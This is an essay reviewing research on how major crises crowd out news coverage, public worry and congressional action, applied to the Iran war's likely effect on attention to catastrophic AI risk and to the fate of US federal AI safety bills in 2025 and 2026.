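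A disaster during the Olympics was about 5 percentage points less likely to appear on the news, a drop equal to half the average rate of coverage, and about 6 points less likely to receive relief. When the top three stories took up an extra 2.4 minutes in the weeks after a disaster, its chance of coverage fell by 4 points and its chance of relief by 3. These estimates hardly changed when Eisensee and Strömberg controlled for how many people each disaster killed or affected.

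The evidence for an effect on coverage is stronger than the evidence for an effect on relief. During the Olympics, relief fell slightly more than coverage did, and lost coverage alone cannot explain the difference. It may well be due to chance, because only 448 of the disasters happened close enough to an Olympics to be counted. A large event might also distract officials directly, regardless of what is on television. To check for this, Eisensee and Strömberg left out the four summer Games that had caused political disputes, and still found less relief during the others. They also left out the third of each year with the most crowded news, when a major scandal or attack might have occupied officials, and the effects were at least as large.

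Crowding out mainly affected disasters that editors would show only if they had time to fill. The Indian Ocean earthquake of 2004 would have led the news on any day, and many small floods would never have appeared. For disasters between these extremes, Eisensee and Strömberg estimate that a television story raised the chance of relief by about 68 percentage points, with a wide margin of error. They think the average effect across all disasters is unlikely to exceed 16 points.

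Much of the news about catastrophic AI risk is probably in this middle group. A research group's warning or a new survey of experts is seldom urgent, so an editor can hold it for a week or drop it. But a fatal accident caused by an AI system would make the news even in wartime.

Eisensee and Strömberg also found that the networks were about 7 percentage points more likely to cover a disaster if they had shown one of the same type on another continent in the previous three days. They had wondered whether one disaster would instead make editors weary of the next. A flood in Bangladesh seems to have a better chance of coverage just after a flood in Brazil than during the Olympics.

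### Actions timed for busy news days

People who want to avoid publicity can release information when the media are busy with a bigger story. On the afternoon of 11 September 2001, Jo Moore, an adviser in Britain's Labour government, wrote to her superiors that it was a very good day to release anything they wanted to bury. Such anecdotes are common, but they don't show whether anyone does this regularly.

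*Attack When the World Is Not Watching?* (2018), by Ruben Durante and Ekaterina Zhuravskaya, compares the dates of Israeli attacks in the Israeli-Palestinian conflict with a calendar of American elections, inaugurations and major sporting events from 2001 to 2011. Israel carried out attacks on 53.2 per cent of the days just before such events and on 38.7 per cent of other days, according to Zhuravskaya's summary of the research, *Independent Media and Contemporary Military Doctrines* (2017). Palestinian attacks showed no sign of similar timing.

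Several details suggest that the timing was deliberate. The pattern appeared only for operations with heavy weapons, which were more likely to kill civilians and so bring bad publicity. It did not appear for targeted killings, which the Israeli army considered too urgent to postpone, or for American news events that nobody could have predicted. According to Zhuravskaya, attacks came the day before an event rather than on the day itself because American television reported casualty numbers at once but usually showed interviews with relatives and pictures of funerals a day later, when the election or the match was dominating the news.

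This is evidence that a government expected other news to crowd out coverage of the attacks and planned for it, but it doesn't measure how much coverage the attacks lost. If such planning is common, the stories missing on a crowded news day aren't all lost by chance, because somebody wanted people to miss some of them.

AI companies have a similar incentive to release bad news when the media is busy with other stories. A company that has to disclose a failed safety test, or wants to weaken a public commitment, can often choose when to do so. Wars are hard for outsiders to predict, but once one has started, a company can be fairly confident that the news will be crowded for the next few weeks.

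### Measuring the effect of the Iran war on AI news

The Iran war began on 28 February 2026, so researchers can check whether AI coverage changed after that date. The simplest test would compare the number of AI stories in the weeks before and after. It could easily give the wrong answer, partly because the Winter Olympics in Italy had ended only six days before the war began. If the Games had already pushed some AI stories out of the news, the February count would be below normal, and the war would seem to have displaced fewer of them than it did.

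AI coverage was also growing before the war, so the war could have held it back without causing a visible fall, as the election may have done with coverage of StarLink. The method Rauchfleisch and colleagues used for climate change would address both difficulties. A researcher would count AI stories per day in the same outlets for a year or more up to 27 February, project the counts forward with their trend, and compare the projection with the actual counts.

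The count of AI stories should separate at least three kinds. Articles about AI in the war could increase while all other AI news fell, and a single total would hide the fall. Business news about AI companies might hold steady, because financial reporters are less likely than others to switch to covering a war and investors still want to know about earnings. Stories about catastrophic risk depend more on general editors with space to fill, so they are the most likely to decline. There are also fewer of them than of the other kinds, so even a large decline would hardly show in the total.

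Changes in the amount of AI news also make the war's effect hard to measure. If a company released an important model in March, the extra coverage could conceal the effect of the war. If there was little AI news to report that month, the resulting fall in coverage would be wrongly attributed to the war. A comparison like Eisensee and Strömberg's would help. Researchers could collect AI events of similar importance, note how long the top three stories ran on the evening news on the day of each event, and see whether similar events received less coverage when the news was crowded. They should choose events whose dates AI companies don't control, such as court rulings, because Durante and Zhuravskaya's findings suggest that people may time unwelcome announcements for busy days. Busy days would then have more of these announcements than usual, so the events being compared would differ in kind.

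Search data would be quicker to obtain but are easy to misread. Google Trends shows a term's share of all searches, on a scale from 0 to 100. When millions of people look up news of a war, the score for AI can fall even if as many people search for AI as before.

If the war displaced coverage of AI risk, that coverage should have fallen furthest below its projected level in the weeks with the most war news. If the rule in the media storm protocols is a fair guide, most of the effect would be over by the end of May, even if the fighting continued.

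## Whether a new crisis makes people worry less about older threats

Even if the Iran war reduced news about AI risk, people may have stayed just as worried about that risk. Studies of climate change during the COVID-19 pandemic suggest that a new crisis greatly reduces attention to an older threat but reduces worry about it only a little. But concern about climate change fell after the 2008 financial crisis. Public opinion on AI today may be more like opinion on climate change in 2008 than in 2020.

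### Limited worry and limited attention

The psychologist Elke Weber proposed the idea of a finite pool of worry in the 1990s to explain why concern about the environment rises and falls. Because people have limited emotional resources for worrying, someone who becomes more worried about one threat should become less worried about others. Immediate threats should draw more worry than distant ones. Some later studies supported her idea. After the 2011 earthquake and nuclear accident in Japan, researchers found that people had become more anxious about some hazards and less anxious about others, including global warming and chemical food additives.

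The finite pool of attention is a more modest idea than the finite pool of worry. *Examining evidence for the Finite Pool of Worry* (Sisco, Constantino and colleagues, 2023) defines it as people paying less attention to other threats when they pay more attention to one. They may still be just as worried about the other threats, whereas a finite pool of worry would reduce that concern as well.

Both ideas predict that people will read and talk less about climate change during a pandemic, so a fall in tweets about it can't show which is right, but surveys can. If worry is limited, people should tell pollsters they are less worried about climate change than before. If only attention is limited, they should give the same answer as before, even if they have hardly thought about the subject for months. Fear of one threat might instead make people more fearful of others, which psychologists call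 affect generalisation. In that case, worry about climate change should rise.

Weber's hypothesis also implies that the people who became most worried about the virus should show the largest drop in worry about climate change. This is a stricter test than a drop in the national average, which could have many other causes.

### Surveys before and during the pandemic

COVID-19 was a good test because it was frightening, arrived suddenly and had nothing to do with climate politics. For *Effect of “finite pool of worry” and COVID-19* (2021), Evensen, Whitmarsh and colleagues surveyed 1,858 people in the United Kingdom in April 2019 and again in June 2020, after three months of lockdown. Answers to three of four questions about how serious climate change is did not change significantly. The average answer to the fourth, about its seriousness for "you and your family", fell by 0.10 on a five-point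 scale. People became very slightly more convinced that climate change is real and that humans cause it. When asked which was the bigger threat to the future of the world, 55 per cent chose climate change and 33 per cent chose COVID-19. The two were almost level when the question was about the UK.

Meanwhile, people in the UK were paying much less attention to climate change. The word "climate" appeared in 0.145 per cent of tweets sent from the UK in the year to February 2020, but 0.064 per cent from March to August.

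Most of the fourteen months between the two surveys came before the pandemic, so school strikes, Australian wildfires and a British law requiring net-zero emissions by 2050 could have raised concern before the virus lowered it again. Evensen and colleagues think this is unlikely to explain their result, partly because views changed no differently among people who had heard about the strikes or the fires than among those who had not. A more serious limitation is that their questions were about beliefs. Someone can consider climate change very serious without feeling worried about it, so the survey tests Weber's hypothesis only indirectly.

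In *Did concern about COVID-19 drain from a ‘finite pool of worry’*, Gregersen, Doran and colleagues (2022) compared how worried 7,998 people in Norway said they were about climate change in January 2020, before the virus had reached the country, with the same people's answers a year later. Their worry fell by a small but statistically significant amount. Among everyone who took part in either year, the average went from 3.48 to 3.39 on a five-point scale. People born in 1980 or later showed no significant fall.

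The results for individuals do not fit Weber's hypothesis, although the overall result looks like modest support for it. In the second survey, 2,065 respondents also said how worried they were that they or their family would catch the virus. Worry about climate change had not fallen more among those who worried more about infection, and they tended to be slightly more worried about climate change than other people. The younger respondents were about as worried about the virus as most older ones, yet their worry about climate change stayed about the same.

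This evidence is weaker than it first appears. Norway had few deaths and its people were not very worried about catching the virus, so the new worry may have been too small to reduce older worries much. The survey also asked only about infection, so it could have missed people whose main worry was losing their job.

Sisco and colleagues measured both worry and attention in the United States, Italy and China. As people became more worried about COVID-19 and paid more attention to it, their attention to climate change fell, but their worry about climate change did not. Weber was one of the researchers, so she helped produce evidence against her own hypothesis.

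*A Finite Pool of Worry or a Finite Pool of Attention?* (Sisco, Constantino and colleagues, 2020), an early version of the work, drew on about 20,000 survey responses, 17.6 million tweets and 82,000 news articles. When a person's worry about COVID-19 increased, their worry about climate change tended to increase too. Seeing the two threats as similar explained only part of this pattern. Attention to terrorism also fell, but worry about it did not. Attention to unemployment and the economy, however, rose along with attention to the virus. Similarly, Zhu found that news about the Persian Gulf increased concern about the recession in 1990. A crisis seems to draw attention to its own consequences and away from subjects that people consider unrelated to it.

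In *Climate change worry in the times of the COVID-19 pandemic*, Stefkovics and colleagues found in two large European surveys that worry about climate change had increased in several countries. Across these studies, the pandemic's effect on worry ranged from a small decrease to an increase, while attention to climate change fell in every study that measured it.

### Evidence from social media

Research on Twitter led to a different conclusion. Oleg Smirnov and Pei-Hsun Hsieh (2022), in *COVID-19, climate change, and the finite pool of worry*, found that people posted fewer tweets about climate change when COVID-19 cases and deaths were higher. Tweets mentioning climate change fell from about 8 million in 2019 to 5.6 million in 2020 and 5.3 million in 2021, according to a university press release, *When society worries about COVID, concerns about climate change subside* (2022). The tweets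 people did post expressed less fear and anger. Smirnov and Hsieh took these findings as support for the finite pool of worry.

A larger study, *Finite pool of worry and emotions in climate change tweets during COVID-19* (2025), used three standard word lists to measure emotion in nearly 24 million tweets from 2018 to 2022. It found fewer expressions of fear and anxiety about climate change when COVID-19 surged. The effect was strongest in 2020 and weakened in each of the next two years, even though the virus was still killing many people. If worry about the virus does push out other worries, it seems to do so mainly while the threat is new.

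Limited attention would explain the fall in the number of tweets just as well as limited worry, so only the change in tone favours Weber's hypothesis. But the tone might have changed because the mix of people tweeting changed. Suppose that in March 2020 the most anxious users switched to tweeting about the virus, while scientists and campaign groups carried on posting about climate change. The average climate tweet would become calmer even though nobody had become less worried. Panel surveys are better evidence about worry because the same people answer each time.

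Surveys have a weakness too. Spisak, State and colleagues (2022) point out in *Large-scale decrease in the social salience of climate change* that people may claim to care about climate change because it sounds good, while doing very little about it. But such exaggeration could hide a fall in worry between two surveys only if it were greater in the second.

Spisak and colleagues looked instead at what Americans shared on Facebook. Before 24 March 2020, links about climate change typically made up 0.25 per cent of all the links people shared in a day. From then until early August they made up 0.05 per cent, a fall of 80 per cent. The number of climate links also fell, so the decline wasn't just due to people sharing more links about other things. Sharing of climate links rose again that autumn during record wildfires, most of all in the western states, and then dropped back. Evidently, climate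 change could still get people's attention when an event made it urgent.

A new crisis may reduce support for action on an older threat by drawing attention away from it, even if people stay just as worried about it. In an experiment by Bostrom and colleagues, reported in *Credible Threat*, Americans tended to support policies against whichever threat they were focusing on at the time, climate change or the coronavirus.

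### Evidence from the war in Ukraine

Only a few studies have looked at how war, rather than a pandemic, affects other worries. *Beyond the finite pool of worry* (Błaszczyk and Dyczek, 2025) analysed a telephone survey of 2,014 Ukrainians from the autumn of 2023, more than a year and a half after Russia's full-scale invasion. Respondents rated from 0 to 10 how much the war had affected their lives, and said how worried they were about personally experiencing bad weather linked to climate change in the next three years.

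Just over half answered 10, meaning that their life had changed completely. Of these, 56 per cent were rather or very worried about the weather, compared with 44 per cent of those who answered between 0 and 5. If worry were limited, the people hit hardest by the war should have worried least about other things. The difference remained after Błaszczyk and Dyczek accounted for age, sex and region. They suggest that a severe shock can make people more alert to other dangers because it destroys their assumption that the world is safe.

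A simpler explanation is that some people give extreme answers to any question, and would choose 10 for the war and "very worried" for the weather. Worry also didn't rise steadily with the effect of the war, since only 40 per cent of those who answered between 6 and 9 were worried about the weather. Nobody asked the same people before the invasion, so the survey can't show whether the war changed their minds. It does show that many people can worry about the climate during a war.

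Most Americans follow the Iran war through the news, so studies of people watching a war from a distance are more relevant to AI. Błaszczyk and Dyczek describe two such studies, with conflicting results. Genschel and colleagues found that Europeans supported climate policies less when a survey mentioned Russian aggression or COVID-19 than when it mentioned only climate change. Rinscheid and Koos found that the war in Ukraine did not make Germans less willing to support climate action. Both studies measured support for policy, so neither directly shows whether people had become less worried.

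### Why concern fell after 2008

The best evidence for Weber's hypothesis comes from the recession that began in late 2007 and deepened with the 2008 financial crisis. The economists Matthew Kahn and Matthew Kotchen compared American states and found that when a state's unemployment rose, its residents searched Google less for "global warming" and more for "unemployment". Residents also became less likely to say that global warming was happening. Lyle Scruggs and Salil Benegal examined three decades of American polls and concluded that economic insecurity was the most likely cause of the fall in concern about global warming after 2008. They found a similar pattern in Europe.

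These studies found a change in belief as well as in attention. *Economic Conditions and Public Opinion on Climate Change* uses motivated reasoning to explain why someone afraid of losing their job would start to doubt climate science. People who want the government to put the economy first feel more comfortable with that preference if they decide that the environmental problem isn't so serious. This process differs from running out of worry, although both would lower concern about climate change in a recession.

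It is less clear whose concern changes. *Do opinions regarding climate change adjust to economic conditions?* (2021) summarises a study that followed the same Americans over time and found that the economy meaningfully affected concern only among people in the labour force. *Economic Conditions and Public Opinion on Climate Change* puts more weight on the general state of the economy than on a person's own income or employment. Both findings can hold if people react to the risk of losing a job as well as to losing one.

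But money worries can't be the whole explanation. American unemployment was higher in April 2020 than at any time in the earlier recession, yet concern about climate change did not collapse. Resources for the Future (2020), a research institute in Washington, found that the group of Americans who cared deeply about the issue had grown. However, governments replaced much of the income people lost in 2020, and the downturn was short, so it may have caused less lasting insecurity than the one in 2008.

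Political leaders may also have influenced the public. Brulle, Carmichael and Jenkins, in *Shifting public opinion on climate change* (2012), combined 74 surveys into a quarterly measure of Americans' concern about the climate from 2002 to 2010. They found that the state of the economy and signals from political leaders had the largest effects, while scientific information had very little effect and extreme weather had none. The Republican presidential candidate in 2008, John McCain, had proposed limits on emissions, but by 2010 most Republican politicians opposed them. Voters who trusted the party could have changed their minds for that reason, even if their own finances were fine.

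The recession and the Republican change of position happened at almost the same time, so national polls can't easily separate their effects. Brulle and colleagues had only 36 quarters of data to compare five possible influences. Comparing states is more useful, because national politicians' statements reach every state while unemployment rises more in some than in others. This comparison suggests the economy had its own effect. But Kahn and Kotchen found that the economy's effect on searches depended on a state's politics, so the two influences probably worked together.

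The other possibility is that by 2020 people had already made up their minds. Evensen and colleagues suggest that climate change had become a permanent worry for many people in the UK over the previous decade, and Resources for the Future describes American opinion as increasingly entrenched. In E&E News' *Skepticism soared during the last recession. Will it again?*, Yale climate communication director Anthony Leiserowitz predicted that views on climate change would stay steady in a later downturn while voters' attention moved to the economy, but he warned that circumstances were very different from 2008.

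These explanations are compatible. A recession or a party's change of position can probably move opinion much further when people haven't yet settled on a view. The evidence can't confirm this, because 2008 and 2020 differed in many other ways, but it would explain why two severe downturns had such different effects on concern about the same threat.

### Rivalry between the dangers of AI

Few researchers have tested whether other worries displace concern about AI, and the best-known test is about whether concern about one danger of AI displaces concern about another. Some critics argue that talk of human extinction distracts people from harm that AI already does, such as biased decisions and misinformation. Hoes and Gilardi tested this claim in three online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people in the United States and the United Kingdom (*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract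 from its immediate harms*, 2025). Participants read five news headlines, each with a short introduction, about AI's existential risks, its immediate harms or its benefits. A control group read none. Everyone then rated AI's possible effects.

Reading about existential risk made people rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. It did not consistently make them less concerned about AI's immediate harms. In the first experiment, they rated AI as slightly more capable of causing those harms too.

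One result pointed the other way. In the second experiment, people who had read about existential risk thought immediate harms would matter less if they occurred, by 0.42 points on a ten-point scale. The difference just missed statistical significance after correcting for the large number of hypotheses. The third experiment, which was larger and asked each person to rate every risk, found no such effect, so the earlier result may well have been chance. In all groups, people thought immediate harms were more likely than existential ones.

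These experiments are good evidence against the simplest form of the distraction argument, in which a person who hears about extinction stops caring about bias. They don't address what governments and funders do. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that existential risk could still draw regulators' attention or research money away from present harms, even if the public cared just as much about those harms.

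These results are also weak evidence about whether a war or rising prices would reduce concern about AI. Every headline was about AI, so a story about one danger of AI could easily remind readers of another, as may have happened with environmental news in Sweden. A story about missile strikes or the price of petrol would not remind most people of AI. Participants also gave their ratings soon after reading a few headlines, whereas a war can dominate the news for weeks.

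An experiment could test whether a new crisis reduces worry about AI by giving some people news about a war or rising prices, giving others unrelated news, and then asking everyone about AI. It should measure how worried people are about AI separately from how readily they think of it.

### What the climate studies imply for AI

The finding about attention probably applies to AI risk. It held in several countries and on more than one social media platform, and the likely cause is that people have limited time, whatever the older threat is. During a large enough crisis, we should expect people to read, share and talk less about AI risk, unless they see AI as part of the crisis.

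Worry about AI may not hold up as well in a new crisis as worry about climate change did in 2020. By then, climate change had been a major public issue for more than thirty years, and many people had a firm opinion on it. Most people had given AI little thought before the release of ChatGPT in late 2022. Hoes and Gilardi's results suggest that opinion on AI moved easily in 2024. Five headlines shifted people's ratings of AI's catastrophic potential by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale, while a year of the pandemic lowered Norwegians' worry about climate change by about a tenth of a point. The questions were different, and the effect of the headlines may have worn off within days. Even so, if a few headlines can increase worry about AI, a new crisis could probably reduce it easily too.

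Political leaders may also be able to sway opinion on AI, because many voters don't yet side with either party on it. If a president argued during a war that the country could not risk slowing AI down, supporters might decide that the danger had been exaggerated, as some Republicans seem to have done with climate change after 2008. Concern that fell for this reason might not recover when the war ended.

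A recession could affect concern about AI differently from concern about climate change. People worried about their jobs may see climate policy as a cost, but they may see AI as one of the reasons their jobs are at risk, so concern about AI and employment could rise. Worry about losing control of AI would not necessarily rise with it. That danger is easier to doubt because nobody has experienced it, and people who want economic growth above all have a motive to doubt it.

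The Iran war offers a chance to test this if a survey asked people about AI shortly before the war began and questioned them again later. Enough people worry about AI for a fall to show. The most useful comparison would be between individuals, as in the Norwegian study. If people can only worry so much, those who became most worried about the war should have lost the most worry about AI. If worry about AI instead fell mainly among supporters of one party, regardless of how much they worried about the war, political leaders would be the more likely cause.

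## How legislatures with little time choose which problems to act on

People can stay worried about AI during a war, but their worry leads to new laws only if a legislature finds time to pass them. The United States Congress has very little time, and it passed almost no AI legislation in 2025 and 2026. This is partly because of spending fights and the election calendar, but more because members disagree about how to regulate AI and whether to override state laws.

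### Many committees and one floor

Congress can study many problems at once but can decide on only a few. Each chamber has about twenty committees, so one can hear witnesses on farm subsidies while another examines a weapons programme. But to pass a bill, the full House or Senate has to leave other bills waiting. Political scientists call this move from working on many issues at once to taking up one the serial shift. Lewallen points out in *The influence of conflict on agenda setting in the US Congress* that when leaders prioritise an issue, they also prioritise the advocates and disputes that come with it.

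Congress has limited capacity to hold hearings and pass laws. Each chamber meets on fewer than 200 days in most years. *The Issue Dynamics of Congressional Capacity* (Lewallen, Theriault and Jones, 2020) covers 21,830 committee hearings from 1971 to 2010, more than a third of the total, so committees held at most about 1,600 hearings a year on average. In 2023 and 2024 members introduced more than 15,000 bills, but Congress enacted only 274 laws, many of them minor.

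Floor time is scarcest in the Senate, where ending debate on a contested bill takes 60 of the 100 votes and the steps before a final vote can take most of a week. Senators can skip those steps by unanimous consent, but a single objection blocks this.

A dispute over one bill can also hold up unrelated business. In March 2015 the Senate took up a bill against human trafficking that had wide support. Democrats then noticed that it restricted spending on abortion services, and the resulting fight delayed a vote on Loretta Lynch's nomination as attorney general. The bill eventually passed 99 to 0. Lewallen and colleagues trace the dispute to the committee hearing, where every witness supported the bill but none discussed its text in much detail.

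More hearings on AI wouldn't necessarily bring a law closer. Only 31 per cent of the science and technology hearings that Lewallen and colleagues coded dealt with a proposed solution, while the rest examined a problem or an existing programme. Across all issues, 44 per cent of hearings dealt with a proposed solution. The science and technology share also fell by about 4 percentage points with each new two-year Congress, the steepest fall for any issue. The data end in 2010, but they suggest that committees can pay a lot of attention to a technology without considering what to do about it.

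Conflict on the floor can also make committee work harder. Lewallen found that when an issue caused more disagreement at the decision stage, committee members attached more statements of their own views to reports on it. The relationship was short-lived, and he is most confident of it in three areas, including science and technology. Conflict on the floor over AI might therefore make the next AI bill more contentious in committee.

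### Sudden change and policy windows

*The Politics of Attention* (Jones and Baumgartner, 2005) argues that scientists, agencies and lobbyists supply far more information than policymakers can use, so the difficulty is sorting it. The officials, legislators and interest groups who usually handle a subject tend to filter out whatever doesn't fit their view of it. Policy then stays much the same while evidence builds up. When the subject reaches the leaders, they often respond with a large change instead of the series of small ones they could have made earlier. Political scientists call this pattern punctuated equilibrium. Federal spending follows it, with most programmes changing little from year to year and a few changing enormously.

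If this is right, several years without an AI law are poor evidence that none will pass the next year, or that legislators have heard nothing about the risk.

In *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), the political scientist John Kingdon tried to explain when governments take up a problem. He described three streams that run mostly separately. People come to see a condition as a problem, specialists work out proposals, and the political situation shifts with elections and the public mood. When the three come together, a policy window opens, and somebody with a proposal ready can get it adopted. Windows close quickly because the event that opened one may fade from the news, officials may leave, or people may feel that they have already dealt with the problem.

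In 2026 AI had the first two of Kingdon's streams, problems and policies, but not the third, politics. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) reports that Trump administration officials who had dismissed the security risks of AI began to take them seriously after Anthropic announced its Mythos model in April. The model had an unprecedented ability to find and exploit weaknesses in computer systems. More incidents followed that summer. By September the heads of several AI companies were asking for government oversight and members of Congress had bills ready, but President Trump was calling the issue a hoax.

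Congress can act fast if the politics allow it. ABC News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026) cites the 2008 bank rescue and the response to COVID-19, when presidents worked with the opposing party. Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, said that Congress never does anything "until we have a holy heck moment". In both crises, the damage was already visible and the president wanted a law, but neither was true of catastrophic AI risk in 2026.

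Observers of AI policy use the word "window" to mean either time on the Senate floor or political interest in AI. On 16 September Everett and Gold (2026) reported in *Congress’ AI safety window is closing* that the chance to act before the November midterms had almost gone. A month later Hashim (2026) wrote in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that the policy window felt wide open. Both could be right, because Everett and Gold were writing about floor time and Hashim about political interest, which can continue after a legislative session ends and its unpassed bills expire.

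### How far AI bills got

Very few of the many AI bills introduced in Congress have become law. AIPolis' *A Framework for Federal AI Policy*, citing a Brennan Center for Justice tracker, counts more than 150 in the Congress of 2023 and 2024, none of which became law. At the end of 2025, Steptoe's *Federal AI Legislative Tracker* (2025) listed one enacted AI law from the new Congress, the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which deals with intimate images published without the subject's consent, including fakes made with AI.

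Committees approved eleven AI bills in the summer of 2026, but none had reached the House floor by 17 September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). One of them would have required developers of advanced AI to report incidents and submit to outside audits. Given the serial shift, one would expect a blockage at this stage, after several committees have approved bills and before leaders have picked one.

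However, the House did find time that week to pass a bill about data centres and energy costs. It would require state regulators to consider making data centres pay the full cost of the new power they need. Members could vote for it without taking a position on how dangerous AI is. This suggests that leaders had some floor time for AI and chose to use it on an issue that worried voters but divided members less.

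In Punchbowl News's April survey of senior congressional staff, 74 per cent put the economy among voters' top three issues, 37 per cent healthcare, 23 per cent national security or foreign policy, 18 per cent immigration and 6 per cent AI. The Iran war had begun only weeks earlier, but the low share for national security and foreign policy suggests that AI would have come far behind the economy and healthcare even without the war.

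### Pre-emption and must-pass bills

Supporters of a measure can avoid waiting for separate floor time by adding it to a bill that Congress can't easily let fail, such as annual defence or spending legislation. Members who dislike the addition may still vote for the whole bill. Republicans tried this twice in 2025 with pre-emption, which would allow the federal government to override state AI laws.

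In May 2025, the House passed Trump's budget bill with a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws. *Big Tech seeks 10-year ban on state AI laws* describes how technology companies lobbied the Senate to keep the moratorium, while some Republicans opposed it. On 1 July, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. In November, *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws* (Quinlan, 2025) reported that Republicans were again circulating pre-emption language, and that their leaders were considering adding it to the annual defence bill. Congress passed the defence bill in December without that language.

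Both attempts to pre-empt state AI laws failed because state officials and many legislators in both parties didn't want to give up those laws while there was no federal law to replace them. Lack of time wasn't the cause, since the bills meant to carry pre-emption both reached the floor and became law. The spending fight gave pre-emption an opportunity it wouldn't have had on its own. The defence bill did include rules on how the military and intelligence agencies assess and use AI, according to Tech Policy Press' *December 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup*. A must-pass bill can carry an AI measure through a crowded session, but only if few people object to the measure.

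Trump then acted without Congress, signing an order against state AI laws on 11 December (The Markup, *State AI regulation is in the crosshairs of Trump executive order*, 2025). Everett, in *AI regulation delays plague Congress* (2025), had interpreted the planned order as a message that Trump would make policy if Congress didn't. Senator Steve Daines, a Montana Republican, said he would rather Congress settled the matter, but that senators had thoughtful views on both sides.

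A president can't repeal a state statute by executive order, so the dispute continued. Almost a year later, the privacy group EPIC was still contesting every federal move to pre-empt state law, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

### What stopped the bills of 2026

Pre-emption also divided people who wanted a federal law on AI safety. On 4 June 2026 Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a 269-page draft of the Great American AI Act. It would have overridden state laws on AI development for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The House Democratic Commission on AI opposed it within hours, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). Groups from industry, civil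 society and organised labour opposed it too, and IAPP's *A bipartisan blockbuster bill on AI* notes that neither sponsor had a leadership role on the committee that would handle it.

Bullock thought the draft was the best federal framework for advanced AI anyone had proposed, but that it would do more harm than good unless Congress narrowed its pre-emption of state laws.

The sponsors nevertheless introduced the core of the draft as the FRONTIER Act on 23 July, seven weeks after publishing it, which *Congress moves at tech pace* rightly describes as fast for Congress. *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), from Rep. Trahan's office, defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and puts developers that spend more on AI in higher tiers. The bill still overrode state laws for three years. In September the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation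 joined other organisations in urging senators not to trade strong state laws for weaker federal standards (ARI 2026).

On 10 September, Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* that senators from both parties might introduce an AI safety bill the following week. They were debating whether to let the commerce secretary demand proof that developers were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm, according to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026). By 29 September, the talks had stalled.

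Some Republicans said a crowded schedule made it hard to act on AI. John Thune, the Senate majority leader, was working on the bill but doubted that it would get traction "with everything going on right now". His deputy John Barrasso mentioned the tight timetable and other priorities. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026), which quotes both men, adds that Republican senators did not discuss AI regulation in depth at their policy lunch that day. Senator Rick Scott of Florida asked why anyone expected Congress to manage AI when it hadn't passed a budget. In September, Congress has to agree on spending for the year that begins on 1 October, and in an election year members also want to go home and campaign.

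Thune may also have had the Iran war in mind, but neither he nor Barrasso mentioned it in these remarks. There is better evidence that spending and the election compete for the Senate's time.

Congressional leaders disagreed about how to regulate AI. Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, told Everett and Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, that he wanted to move forward but had no bipartisan agreement. Maria Cantwell, the committee's leading Democrat, opposed pre-empting state laws in exchange for a weak federal standard. Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, said that companies could regulate themselves and that fears of AI wiping out humanity were overstated.

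Warner's attempt to pass a bill on 29 September helps separate the two explanations. He asked for unanimous consent to create an AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department, which would set enforceable standards and see new models at least 45 days before release. If no one had objected, the bill would have passed in minutes, so floor time was not the obstacle. Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026) reports that Cruz objected on the grounds that the bill gave the board and the department too much power and that federal standards had to deal with the "patchwork" of state laws.

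Cruz also said that Congress should not legislate hastily, which is partly a complaint about lack of time. Lack of time and disagreement make each other worse. With months available, senators could have let the committee amend Warner's bill and then debated any remaining disagreements. In the last days before a recess, leaders can pass only what almost nobody opposes. But more time wouldn't have removed the president's opposition, and overriding his veto would take a two-thirds vote in both chambers.

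On the day of Warner's request, Trump and technology executives signed a joint commitment at the White House that makes each company responsible for developing its own technology safely. Kingdon would see a risk in this, because a voluntary agreement can lead people to think that somebody has dealt with the problem.

### The three bills of December 2026

Congress still had some chance to act on AI after the midterms. In early December it had three serious proposals on frontier AI, the most capable models. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the proposals. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up tests of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones.

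| Proposal | Main sponsors | Who tests models | Main requirement |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, revised | Lori Trahan (Democrat) | Independent organisations | Testing, but no binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act | Adam Schiff (Democrat) | Independent organisations | Government approval before a model's release |
| SAFE AI Act, draft | Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs (Democrats), Celeste Maloy (Republican) | Government staff inside companies | Government safety standards for models, and liability for unintended actions that harm others |

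The SAFE AI Act would also let the government limit how fast a company increases its models' capabilities. In effect, this could prevent companies from fully automating AI research. The Act's main weakness is that most of its measures would start only after 18 months.

None of the three bills would override stronger state laws. This removes the objection that had hurt the FRONTIER Act most, but also a provision Republicans wanted. Obernolte, who co-led the original act, was still talking to Trahan in December but had not joined the revised version. Maloy was the only Republican behind any of the three bills, so dropping the provision may have settled one disagreement and created another.

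The MONITOR and SAFE AI proposals both appeared that week, so it is too early to blame their delay on other issues. The revised FRONTIER Act has a longer history, and pre-emption set it back before the September rush did. Any of the three that hasn't become law when the Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse. Its sponsors would then have to start again in the new Congress, where Democrats will have more control over the agenda but Trump will still have his veto.

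Scandals in the AI industry also compete with AI risk for legislators' time. In the same week, committees in both chambers questioned Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia, about chips that had allegedly reached China. Members were already planning further hearings and subpoenas. The scandal may keep AI in the news and make members more willing to regulate the industry, but investigating Nvidia's exports leaves committees less time to work on rules for testing models.

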